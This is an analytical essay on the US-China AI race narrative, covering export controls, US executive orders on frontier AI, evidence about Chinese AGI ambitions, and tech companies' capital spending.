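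In 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. In its final report in 2021, the commission warned that the country was unprepared and that China's progress "should concern all Americans". It wanted the Pentagon to spend five times as much on AI, and the Pentagon's budget requests for AI rose by a factor of 2.25 over the next three years. The commission also wanted tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment, and the government imposed stricter controls than it had recommended.

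### The chip controls of 2022

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had argued that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies.

Some of them also held these views before they had any power. Transformer cites a WIRED report that traced the controls to a few people who had worked at the White House science office or the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre in Washington. One was Jason Matheny, who had studied threats to humanity's survival at Oxford. Profit doesn't explain the controls well, because they cost American chip companies a large market. The AI Now Institute mostly describes the race as an asset to the industry, but it accepts that chip controls made the race a "double-edged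 sword" for companies such as Nvidia.

So rivalry with China shaped the controls, but officials may not have needed to believe in AGI to adopt them. The official reasons in 2022 included weapons, faster military decisions and human rights abuses, and someone with no opinion about AGI could have accepted all of these reasons. Transformer reports that important officials became much more concerned about AGI after OpenAI released ChatGPT, which was after the first controls. They came to think that AGI was near, would arrive suddenly, and would give whoever had it first a decisive strategic advantage.

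Those ideas better explain later policies, such as the January 2025 rule that limited chip sales to much of the world. That month, Axios reporters wrote that every background conversation with Biden's senior staff had come back to China. A press account is weaker evidence than an internal memo, but this one is consistent with what the administration did.

### The case for taking the race seriously

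The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner gave the most urgent version of the argument in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected AI to determine which countries dominate militarily, and thought the Chinese Communist Party would realise this and try to catch up. He concluded that the survival of the free world was at stake, and called for a trillion-dollar programme to build computing centres and power stations.

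Soon afterwards he started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres, and now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. The fund gave him a financial interest in being believed. It is also some evidence that he was sincere, since people seldom stake their careers on forecasts they think are false. But the fund could do well whether or not China was racing, as long as companies kept building data centres.

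Dario Amodei makes a more careful argument for export controls. He thinks powerful AI will bring great economic and military strength, so an authoritarian government that got it first could use it to dominate others. He argues that democracies can prevent this without attacking anybody if they withhold the advanced chips needed to train such AI. In *Machines of Loving Grace* he proposed an "entente" of democracies, an idea he credited to a draft from RAND. The allies would develop AI quickly, deny chips to their rivals, and share the benefits with countries that accepted democracy.

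This is a reasonable argument even for someone who mainly fears losing control of AI. A country that is two years ahead, unlike one that is two months ahead, can spend six months on testing and stay in front. But export controls do not make anyone spend the extra time on safety. The entente could also create a security dilemma, because countries that refused the offer would face a military strengthened by AI and have a good reason to build their own AI faster. The argument also depends on China's aims, which Amodei and Aschenbrenner could not establish from the American side.

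### The same race, opposite policies

President Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, said R1 showed that Trump had been right to revoke the order because it had held American companies back. Wang's advertisement about winning the "AI war" appeared on 21 January, with a link to a five-point plan.

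Neither DeepSeek nor Wang can have caused the decision, because Republicans had promised in their platform six months earlier to repeal the order. They complained that it imposed left-wing ideas as well as hindering innovation. Sacks used the race to defend a choice his party had already made.

The new administration also drew the opposite conclusion about chips. Sacks argued that America would win when the world ran on American technology, so it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to learn to make its own. Nvidia, which wanted to sell the chips, agreed. In December 2025 the administration decided to let Nvidia export its powerful H200 chips to China, as Lawfare's *Rapid Response on the AI Preemption Executive Order* discusses.

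Fear of losing to China can justify both selling chips and withholding them, so it cannot explain either policy on its own. The choice of advisers explains more. Biden's advisers came partly from research centres that worried about catastrophic risks, while several of Trump's came from technology investment and AI companies. The two groups also disagreed about AGI. Sriram Krishnan, one of Trump's AI advisers, called the idea that it was imminent "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". An official who does not think AGI is imminent has less reason to keep chips from a rival and more reason to compete for customers. Beliefs about AGI may therefore have contributed to the shift towards selling chips, although Nvidia also stood to profit from it.

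The race may also have affected which policies officials were willing to consider. Both camps were arguing about how to beat China, so anyone who proposed cooperation risked looking disloyal. When Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel with two Chinese scientists in 2026, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. Nobody has measured how many proposals such suspicion prevented.

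### A Manhattan Project without AGI

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to race to AGI and acquire it. It was unusual for an official body to frame AGI so purely as a race, but Congress did not create the programme within the next year.

Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 begins by saying that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. The plan calls for fewer regulations, faster construction of data centres, more government purchases of AI and pressure on states not to pass their own AI laws. Companies had encouraged this when the White House asked for comments. OpenAI's submission mentioned China more than thirty times and cited it in support of every proposal, including looser copyright rules for the text used in training. But Trump had made dominance the official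 aim in January, before the companies commented, so they could influence the plan's details more than its overall direction.

In November 2025 Trump signed an order for the Genesis Mission and compared it to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. He told the Department of Energy to combine its supercomputers and scientific data into a platform for AI research, to speed up discoveries in fields such as energy and biotechnology. He adopted the commission's comparison but not its goal of AGI. The government may have seen little need to fund a race to AGI because private investors were already paying for one.

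### How companies spread the story

In a 2026 paper, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim trace how technology companies have used the race with China to seek military contracts, export rules and lighter regulation. The Transformer article, which one of them wrote, sets out much of the case. It compares what companies said in advertisements, hearings and submissions to government with what they wanted at the time and with their contracts, donations and links to officials.

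Warnings about a race with China often appear when technology companies face regulation. Meta funded the American Edge Project, a campaign group that ran advertisements in 2025 about the AI race with China, while its chief executive warned that a "patchwork" of state laws would help China. That August, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund that raised more than $100 million. It opposes policies that it says would "enable China to gain global AI superiority". AI Now found the same argument in earlier campaigns against a federal privacy law, a set of antitrust bills in 2022 and an AI accountability bill.

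All this is good evidence that companies use the story when it suits them, but weaker evidence that the story changes what politicians do. Most bills in Congress fail, and the privacy bill also divided members over whether it should override state laws. Companies may have made the same argument just as often in campaigns they lost. Transformer acknowledges that some people who make the argument believe it. It also names CSET and RAND among the groups that influenced Biden's policy, and discloses that its own main funder paid for work at both. Naming them makes its account more credible, since its author had a reason to leave them out.

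In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), law professor Gilad Abiri asks whether dropping safety rules would help a country win the AI race. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that it would. He accepts for the sake of argument that countries are competing, then tests three assumptions: that a lead in AI lasts, that regulation seriously slows innovation, and that the extra speed does more for national security than the rules would have done.

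He thinks all three are false. On the first, he reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. This is a strong objection to the idea that a few months of deregulation could secure a permanent lead, though a believer in the race could answer that a narrow lead makes each month more valuable. On the second, he claims that environmental standards "created Tesla and BYD", which understates the role of subsidies and cheaper batteries.

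Abiri argues from law and strategy, so even if he is right that deregulation is unwise, he has not shown that talk of a race caused it. He writes that many policymakers worldwide have embraced the Regulation Sacrifice since 2022, but the European Union's AI Act, which has binding rules for high-risk systems, entered into force in 2024.

### The states legislate anyway

In 2024 a website paid for by Andreessen Horowitz warned Californians that SB 1047, a bill requiring safety tests on powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. His main stated objection was that it regulated models by their size and cost rather than by the risk of their uses. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. China was at least as strong a competitor by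 then, so fear of China can hardly explain why he vetoed the first bill and signed the second.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Supporters warned that without it America would lose the race to China. The Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to 1. Some senators no doubt believed in the race but cared more about protecting children or states' rights. Still, the argument won almost no votes for the ban in a chamber where suspicion of China is common in both parties.

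Trump tried again in December 2025, ordering the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and threatening to withhold some federal money. Later that month New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, which imposes safety duties on frontier developers. Illinois had already banned AI therapy in August. The White House also wavered on its own policy. In May 2026 Semafor reported that the administration had given OpenAI permission to seek AI regulation in the states.

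The industry won some concessions, as sponsors in California and New York accepted weaker laws than they had first proposed. But companies had also complained about costs and inconsistent rules, so it is unclear how much the argument about China contributed.

### The order that Trump called off

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the company gave it only to selected partners. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, the outgoing head of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting to warn the heads of Wall Street firms about it (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*). Officials then spent weeks negotiating an order that would let companies volunteer their most capable models for government review before release.

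Trump planned to sign the AI executive order on the afternoon of 21 May. Sacks had left his White House post in March, but *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he attended briefings on the order that week and indicated that he would not oppose it. The night before the planned signing, he began to object that a voluntary review could one day become compulsory. The next morning he called Trump without telling White House staff and warned that the order would slow innovation and hurt America in its race with China. *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (Pigman, 2026) attributes this account to Politico and other media.

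The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already flying to Washington. Trump told reporters that America was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead". Twelve days later he signed a new version in private.

Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed the leaked draft, and the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contains the signed order, so anyone can compare the two texts.

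| | Draft of May | Order of 2 June |
|---|---|---|
| Government access to a model before its developer gives it to other trusted partners | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Taking part | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Compulsory licensing | Not authorised | Not authorised |
| Who decides which models the order covers | Director of the National Security Agency | The same |
| Commerce Department's role | Officials consult the head of its standards institute | Officials consult the commerce secretary, through the head of the institute |

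The other changes are minor edits. Both versions contain identically worded promises not to "stifle" innovation and to strengthen America's "global AI dominance". Trump said he had rejected the draft to protect the country's lead, but that lead was already the draft's purpose.

The shorter period could matter to a company that took part. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, supported the order but accepted that such a company would release its models later than one that stayed out. If America's lead is only a few months, a 90-day wait might use up much of it. But a company could keep training its next model while officials tested the last one, so a later release would reduce its income without necessarily slowing its progress towards AGI. It could also refuse to take part or offer fewer days.

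Reporters heard several other explanations for the cancellation. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) quotes a source who said the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation". Another source questioned why the Treasury would have a leading role in finding flaws in AI models, and a government official blamed "egos in general". Gizmodo repeated a Politico report that the most senior chief executives could not attend and had planned to send deputies. The Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies had also been arguing over who should test the models.

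Accounts of the lobbying also conflict. Semafor's sources said Zuckerberg and Elon Musk had helped Sacks persuade the White House. Musk said Trump had spoken to him only after deciding not to sign, and Meta said the same about Zuckerberg. Both men run companies that develop advanced models, so they had a commercial reason to oppose the order. But OpenAI and Anthropic had the same kind of interest and supported it.

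If the press accounts are right, Sacks made the argument about China to Trump privately before the decision, so it may well have influenced him. But Trump also disliked regulation, and he signed nearly the same text twelve days later, when China was no less of a competitor. According to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had worked with Bessent and the national cyber director to revive the order. The argument about China probably helped to delay the order and shorten the review, but companies had also lobbied for a review of only 14 days, which may explain why it was shortened.

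Observers disagreed about who had won. Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, wrote in BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that Sacks had won the battle over the delay but "lost the war". CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order Reveals Accelerationists Still Rule* took the signed order as proof that the administration still had little desire to regulate AI. Both views are reasonable, because neither version of the order required companies to do anything.

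Some of Trump's officials used fear of China to argue for more control. IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* describes a faction led by the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, that wanted tighter restrictions on frontier models in case foreign adversaries turned them into weapons. Later in June, officials thought they faced a danger immediate enough to hold up a leading American company. The government used export-control law to ban Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for about two weeks because officials feared people could get around the models' safeguards.

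### Europe's delay

The European Union has also delayed parts of its AI Act. Most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were due to begin in August 2026. A law that took effect in July 2026 moved them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

When the European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it said that the technical standards companies needed to comply were late, and so were some of the national authorities that would enforce the rules. But it presented the wider package as a way to cut costs and make European companies more competitive. It had announced in April 2025 that it wanted Europe to become a global leader in AI, two months after Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the industry.

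Competition was therefore a stated reason for the package, but the Commission meant ordinary economic competition more than a race to AGI. The missing standards were a real problem and might have forced a delay even if nobody had mentioned America or China, so the race's influence on the delay is unproven. The same law also tightened some rules by adding bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, according to the National Law Review.

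European governments mentioned their rivals more openly when spending money. AI Now describes a €20 billion European plan for large AI computing centres and about €110 billion in investment pledges that President Macron announced at the Paris summit. Companies and governments that want to catch up have to build something, whether or not they also relax the rules.

### Trump refuses to slow down

On 12 September 2026 Amodei called for the industry to slow down together, and Altman and several other rivals indicated they agreed. Trump refused, saying "Whoever wins AI, wins" (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). He called the companies' fears a hoax and asked when business leaders had ever requested regulation that could bankrupt them. Sacks accused Amodei of seeking rules that would protect established companies from newer rivals.

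For years Altman and Amodei had told Washington that America must stay ahead of China. When they wanted to slow down, they could not persuade the president, so the story of a race no longer depended on them. But Trump had other reasons to refuse. He believed that AI was strengthening the economy, and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, was also dismissing the risks as overblown. Trump had been hostile to regulation in May, when Anthropic and OpenAI supported a much smaller measure. He probably meant what he said about China, but he might well have refused without that concern.

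On 29 September Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to internal safety controls, an outside auditor and a committee of directors to oversee them, the Associated Press reported. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. Two weeks earlier Trump had dismissed every safeguard except a smart president, so the accord was a concession, but it did not require anyone to slow down. Frazier and Rozenshtein had written in May that voluntary measures were the upper limit of his frontier AI policy. The government went beyond that limit when it banned Anthropic's two models in June, but the accord stayed within it.

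## Is China racing to AGI, and could the story make it do so?

On 26 September 2026, the day after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington ended, President Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" on AI. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, he put the American lead over China at a year to a year and a half, and said some people thought it was two years. Talk of a lead assumes that both countries are pursuing the same goal, but Chinese companies could compete fiercely with American ones without their government trying to reach AGI first. Even if both governments were trying to reach it first, the winner might not gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could dominate all rivals.

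### How close Chinese companies are

Some Chinese companies openly want to build AGI. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that AGI was his company's goal. At a company conference in September 2025, Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, called AGI a certainty and only a starting point, and said the ultimate aim was a superintelligence that could improve itself. Wu's claim that AGI is inevitable is as plain as any American one, and Alibaba sells the computing power that AGI would need.

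The best Chinese models are not far behind the best American ones. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that they had trailed by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. Trump's estimate of the gap is longer, but he did not say what he was measuring.

The gap in computing power is much wider. Hoje Macau's *IA* (2026) cites another Epoch estimate, that about 72 per cent of the AI computing capacity added worldwide between 2022 and June 2026 is in the United States and about 10 per cent is in China. Chinese organisations also rent advanced chips in data centres abroad, so the Chinese figure understates what they can use.

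Chinese companies probably stay close with so much less computing power partly because following takes less of it than leading. A follower can copy published methods and avoid the leader's dead ends. It can also steal, and TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that the White House has accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to do so. A company could stay seven months behind for years this way without ever being able to overtake the leader. If AGI requires enormous computing power, Chinese companies are more likely to come second than first.

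### What Beijing asks for

The Chinese government's published plans are mostly about using AI widely and making the necessary chips at home. In its 2017 plan, the State Council described AI as a new focus of international competition. In its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025, it told officials to spread AI through industry, science, health care and government, and set targets of more than 70 per cent adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. Officials could make much of the progress towards those targets with existing AI. A government that expected superintelligence before 2030 would probably care less about how many people were using AI assistants by then.

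The Communist Party's proposals for the 2026–30 five-year plan, published in October 2025, called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips and several other core technologies. But China would want its own chips for cars, phones and weapons even if nobody there believed in AGI.

Xi has spoken mainly about cooperation and control. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, he compared AI development to a symphony that countries should play together, and urged them not to stretch the idea of national security too far. Representatives of 29 countries also founded the World AI Cooperation Organisation there, an organisation China had promoted. In November he told Trump that the two countries should ensure AI always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). These speeches are weak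 evidence about whether China is racing, because a country that is behind benefits if the country ahead agrees to share, and a government can want human control of AI while trying to build it first.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) judge that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", though they limit this judgement to what China says and does in public. They point out that secrecy and technology controls like those of the nuclear arms race are not yet visible. They also quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

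The behaviour of Chinese companies supports the view that China is not racing to AGI. DeepSeek and Alibaba have released many of their best models for anyone to download and run. A government that expected the first AGI to rule the world would be unlikely to let its leading companies give their work to the Americans. However, companies that are behind have a commercial reason to give models away, and Beijing has begun to guard some of its AI. TAG24 reports that Beijing blocked Meta from buying an AI agent tool with Chinese founders.

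### The case that China is racing

In March 2023 Zhu Song-Chun, who heads a state-backed institute for general AI in Beijing, urged the government to give AGI the same priority as "two bombs, one satellite", the Mao-era programme to build nuclear weapons and reach space. He was in effect proposing a Chinese Manhattan Project, twenty months before a US commission recommended an American one to Congress. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, told officials to take the development of AGI seriously.

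The Politburo may have meant "general-purpose AI", such as a chatbot, rather than a race to AGI. The Chinese term can mean either, and the Politburo met five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It also told officials to guard against the risks. Zhu's proposal shows that some influential Chinese scientists think about AGI much as American advocates of a race do, but not that the government adopted his plan.

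China's armed forces are certainly interested in AI. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, by He and Heeks, reviews 62 academic publications and a selection of policy documents. Some of these report that the Chinese military is shifting towards "intelligentized warfare", and that Chinese military experts regard AI as a focal point of competition between major powers. But an army can use AI to fly drones and choose targets without AGI. *The Real Stakes of the AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, also describes China as "mobilizing the power of the state to close the gap". That is a fair description of China's chip policy, but it doesn't show that China wants superintelligence.

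Better evidence for the contrary reading came after Dario Amodei and Sam Altman published new appeals for caution on 30 November 2026. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* reports that prominent Chinese advisers at a forum in Hong Kong rejected slowing AI down. Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI, said development mattered more than anything. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University thought AI had already begun to help improve itself, but he also didn't think slowing down was the answer.

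American opponents of a pause have long predicted that China would refuse one, and these remarks support that prediction. But Gao also said regulators should restrict systems that could exceed their design limits or change their own goals. That exception could cover many of the systems that frighten Amodei and Altman. Another adviser, Gong Ke, wanted safety standards and mandatory incident reports, as in civil aviation. If the Chinese government shares these views, a general slowdown would be hard to negotiate, but a ban on particular dangerous systems might be easier.

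Outsiders might also fail to notice a secret programme. The Soviet Union hid its biological weapons programme, and Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles. But a secret effort large enough to overtake the American companies would need many advanced chips, and China has few to spare. It is easier to imagine the government taking over a company such as DeepSeek once its models seemed decisive. The company could work openly until then, so the openness of Chinese companies in 2026 is weak evidence of what Beijing would do when AGI seemed close. The evidence supports Rendall and colleagues, but it concerns present intentions, which a government can change much faster than it can expand chip production.

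### What the winner would get

The argument for a decisive strategic advantage starts from the intelligence explosion Good imagined, which could turn a lead of a few months into an enormous one. The leader's AI might then make a rival's nuclear weapons useless by finding its nuclear submarines and mobile missiles, or by designing an impenetrable missile defence.

Rendall and colleagues also set out the objections. The political scientist James Fearon thinks that a rival could take countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Others expect spies to steal whatever gave the leader its advantage. The leader would also have to manufacture what its AI had designed, such as a missile defence, before benefiting from it.

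Whether a lead in AI would give a country a decisive advantage depends largely on how much AI speeds up technological progress. Rendall and colleagues quote a forecast by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that AI could produce a century of technological progress in a decade. At ten times the usual speed, a seven-month lead would equal about six years of ordinary progress. The United States had a four-year lead with the atomic bomb and did not come to dominate the Soviet Union, though it had few bombs at first and little appetite for another war. At a hundred times the usual speed, seven months would equal 58 years, and an army from 1945 would have had no chance against one from 2003. Nobody knows which speed is closer to the truth, so officials who treat a decisive advantage as certain are guessing.

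The belief could be dangerous even if it is wrong. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, the consultant Paul Triolo warns that a government that thought its rival was close to AGI might attack the rival's data centres. He adds that Beijing might move against Taiwan, which makes the most advanced chips for American companies. Rendall and colleagues have some doubt that an attack would happen, because policymakers tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and both countries have nuclear weapons. But they do not rule one out, because the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

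Leopold Aschenbrenner's plan is for America to use a comfortable lead to make AI safe and then negotiate from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that China would have to let this happen without starting a preventive war. The plan also depends on an American government that would use its lead to work on safety, and they think the Trump administration has shown little sign of wanting to.

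Triolo wrote in 2025 that officials in Beijing knew about the idea that AGI could give a country a decisive advantage, but had probably not thought it through. If he was right, their doubt or inattention made the world safer in one respect, because a government that does not expect AGI to be decisive has less reason to race for it or to attack a rival that is winning. Americans who insist that the winner will take everything may be giving Beijing more reason to do both.

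### Did American pressure change China's course?

Triolo calls the arms race "a self-fulfilling prophecy". In Merton's sense, that would mean China was not racing to AGI when Americans first said it was, and started racing because of what Americans did next. The first claim is plausible, but the second requires evidence that American chip controls or talk of a race changed Chinese decisions.

Beijing resented the controls. According to He and Heeks, it blamed a "cold war mentality" and vowed to counter American "containment". They think this response probably helped spread the story of an AI cold war. By May 2025, according to The Cairo Review, China had retaliated by restricting exports of critical minerals and rare earths. In November 2026 an editorial in the state newspaper China Daily, *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), accused Washington of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation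 on AI while restricting technology exports.

China's spending on chips also increased, but it began long before the controls of October 2022. The government has set up three national investment funds for the chip industry:

| Year | Size of fund | What had happened by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | About 139 billion yuan | No American controls on AI chips |
| 2019 | About 204 billion yuan | American restrictions on the telecoms companies ZTE and Huawei |
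| 2024 | 344 billion yuan | Two rounds of controls on advanced chips |

The third fund was 69 per cent larger than the second, while the second was 47 per cent larger than the first. The controls may have raised spending, but advanced chip factories were also becoming more expensive, and three funds are too few to separate the causes. China would have spent heavily on chips anyway. The 2017 AI plan and the success of ChatGPT would also have led its companies to invest in AI even if no American had mentioned a race.

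The effect on Chinese companies is clearer. Those that could buy Nvidia's chips had little reason to buy worse Chinese ones, even if their government wanted them to. The controls gave them a reason, and Huawei began rebuilding the whole supply chain in China. When Washington later allowed sales of Nvidia's H200, few orders came. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attributed this to China's effort to "build out their own chip stack", which he thought was probably many years behind, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. His explanation counts against his own administration's earlier argument that selling chips would keep China dependent on American technology.

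So the controls probably pushed China to become self-reliant in chips sooner, but they also made it harder for China to reach AGI. Liang said in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem was the ban on advanced chips, and never money. American policy may therefore have made China more determined to compete but less able to, at least until its own chips improve.

The evidence that the story made the Chinese state seek AGI is much weaker. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the story takes hold, which is a reasonable forecast but doesn't show that this has happened. China's published plans still favour wide use of AI over a sprint to superintelligence, and its urgency about chips is a response to export controls that would have hurt it whatever Americans said about AGI. Proving that the prophecy fulfilled itself would require evidence, so far missing, that Chinese leaders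 adopted AGI as a goal because they feared an American one.

### Talks between the two governments

Talks could matter a great deal if each government would hold back only when it expected the other to. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to begin a dialogue on AI. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng chaired the first session in September, as part of trade talks in the United States, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. During Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the two sides agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to meet again in November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

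Trump was already setting limits on sharing with China, telling reporters who asked about it, "I'm not looking to open it up." He also wanted to call the technology "super intelligence" and said that Xi liked the name. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording. The two countries thus only partly agreed on a name, which would not have committed either of them to anything.

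Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to compare methods of testing advanced models before release and to warn each other of serious incidents, while continuing to compete, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later the American government restricted remote access to advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected. Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions. TechRadar notes that neither government explained how it would check this.

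The governments set the next session of the dialogue for 27 November, but it is unclear what, if anything, the session produced. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to Chinese state television, had proposed that the two sides define a "major risk", decide which incidents to report and how quickly, and settle what happens to a government that fails to report one. A duty to report with a deadline and a penalty would go well beyond the channel agreed in September.

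The countries could still be racing despite all this. The United States and the Soviet Union kept building missiles after they set up a hotline in 1963. An incident channel might keep an accident from turning into a war, but it would not show either side what the other was building. The governments would learn that only if they let each other check how they were using their largest data centres, and Trump had just said he did not want to open anything up.

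## Does the story drive investment?

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, which run many of the largest data centres, expected in October 2026 that their capital spending for the year would be $720–740 billion, mostly on chips, buildings and power equipment. They spent $416.4 billion in 2025, according to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), so they planned a rise of 73 to 78 per cent. These sums are far larger than the spending in the European plan for AI computing centres.

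| Billions of dollars | Spent in 2025 | Plan for 2026, as of April | As of July | As of October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 134.7 | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 91.5 | 180–190 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 72.2 | 125–145 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 118 | 190 | 175 | 170 |
| Total | 416.4 | 695–725 | 720–745 | 720–740 |

Bloomberg's total for 2025 was lower, at $359 billion, according to Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026). The July and October plans come from the October edition of *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), which reports that Microsoft blamed its latest cut on other companies delivering capacity late. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027 unless the industry slows down seriously.

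### What executives said

On an earnings call in July 2024, an analyst asked Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, whether the company might build too much. Pichai replied that "the risk of under-investing is dramatically greater than the risk of over-investing", and that any spare capacity would stay useful for a long time, as Fierce Network reported. His answer does not depend on AGI, because a cloud company that runs out of computers loses business whatever its customers want to use them for.

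Mark Zuckerberg has linked Meta's spending to superintelligence much more directly. In a September 2025 interview on the podcast Access (Zuckerberg and Heath, 2025), he said an AI bubble was "quite possible" and that misspending "a couple of hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate. But he thought the risk was "higher on the other side" (Molla, *Zuckerberg*). He was more worried about building too slowly if superintelligence turned out to be possible (Fortune, 2025).

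Zuckerberg said this on a podcast, but he told investors much the same thing six weeks later, on Meta's earnings call of 29 October. According to a paraphrase that the investor Gene Munster (2025) posted during the call, Zuckerberg said he would overbuild for the most optimistic case for superintelligence.

In 2026 executives at the cloud companies talked mostly about customers. In April Pichai said that Alphabet was "compute constrained" and would have earned more from its cloud business if it could have met demand, as InvestorPlace's *AI's $700 Billion Question* (2026) reported. In October Andy Jassy of Amazon called AI a "once in a lifetime opportunity" and predicted that its cloud business could grow by more than 40 per cent in each of the next two years. Fitzgerald counted uses of the word "superintelligence" on the October calls and found none at Amazon or Google. Executives may believe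 in superintelligence and avoid the word because shareholders keep asking about returns. Still, these two companies account for about 57 per cent of the planned spending, and they could defend that spending to investors without using the word.

### A bet on a small chance

Suppose a company is considering a $100 billion investment in data centres, and expects ordinary customers to pay back only $80 billion in today's money. It would lose $20 billion, so it should not build. Now suppose the data centres would also raise its chance of reaching AGI first by one percentage point, and that winning is worth $5 trillion. That adds 1% of $5 trillion, or $50 billion, and turns the expected loss into an expected gain of $30 billion. An increase of 0.4 percentage points would be enough to break even.

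This is a valid way to reason, but nobody can measure either the prize or the chance of winning it. If rivals would catch up within a few months, making the prize worth only $500 billion, the company would need to raise its chance of winning by four percentage points to break even. The increase may also disappear if competitors raise their spending too. Three equal companies that each spend $100 billion have the same chances of finishing first as three that each spend $50 billion, although AGI might arrive sooner.

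Investment depends more on the expected reward for building AGI first than on whether AGI seems inevitable. An executive who is certain that AGI is coming, but expects every large company to have it within a month of the first, has little reason to overbuild. One who thinks AGI is only 5 per cent likely may still spend heavily if she expects the first company to build it to capture the whole market.

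Pichai's point about spare capacity means Alphabet would lose less if the hoped-for payoff never came. But about 65 per cent of what it spent on technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 went on servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years, while data centres last between seven and forty. Alphabet therefore has to earn a return on most of this spending fairly quickly.

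### How much customers explain

The simplest explanation for the spending is that customers want more AI than the companies can supply. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in 2025 to almost $4.6 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times (*Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing*, 2026). It was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion in the same period of 2025, according to Moran (*Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, 2026). OpenAI expected to end 2025 with annualised revenue of about $20 billion, according to Asianet Newsable (*Why Anthropic's IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI's*).

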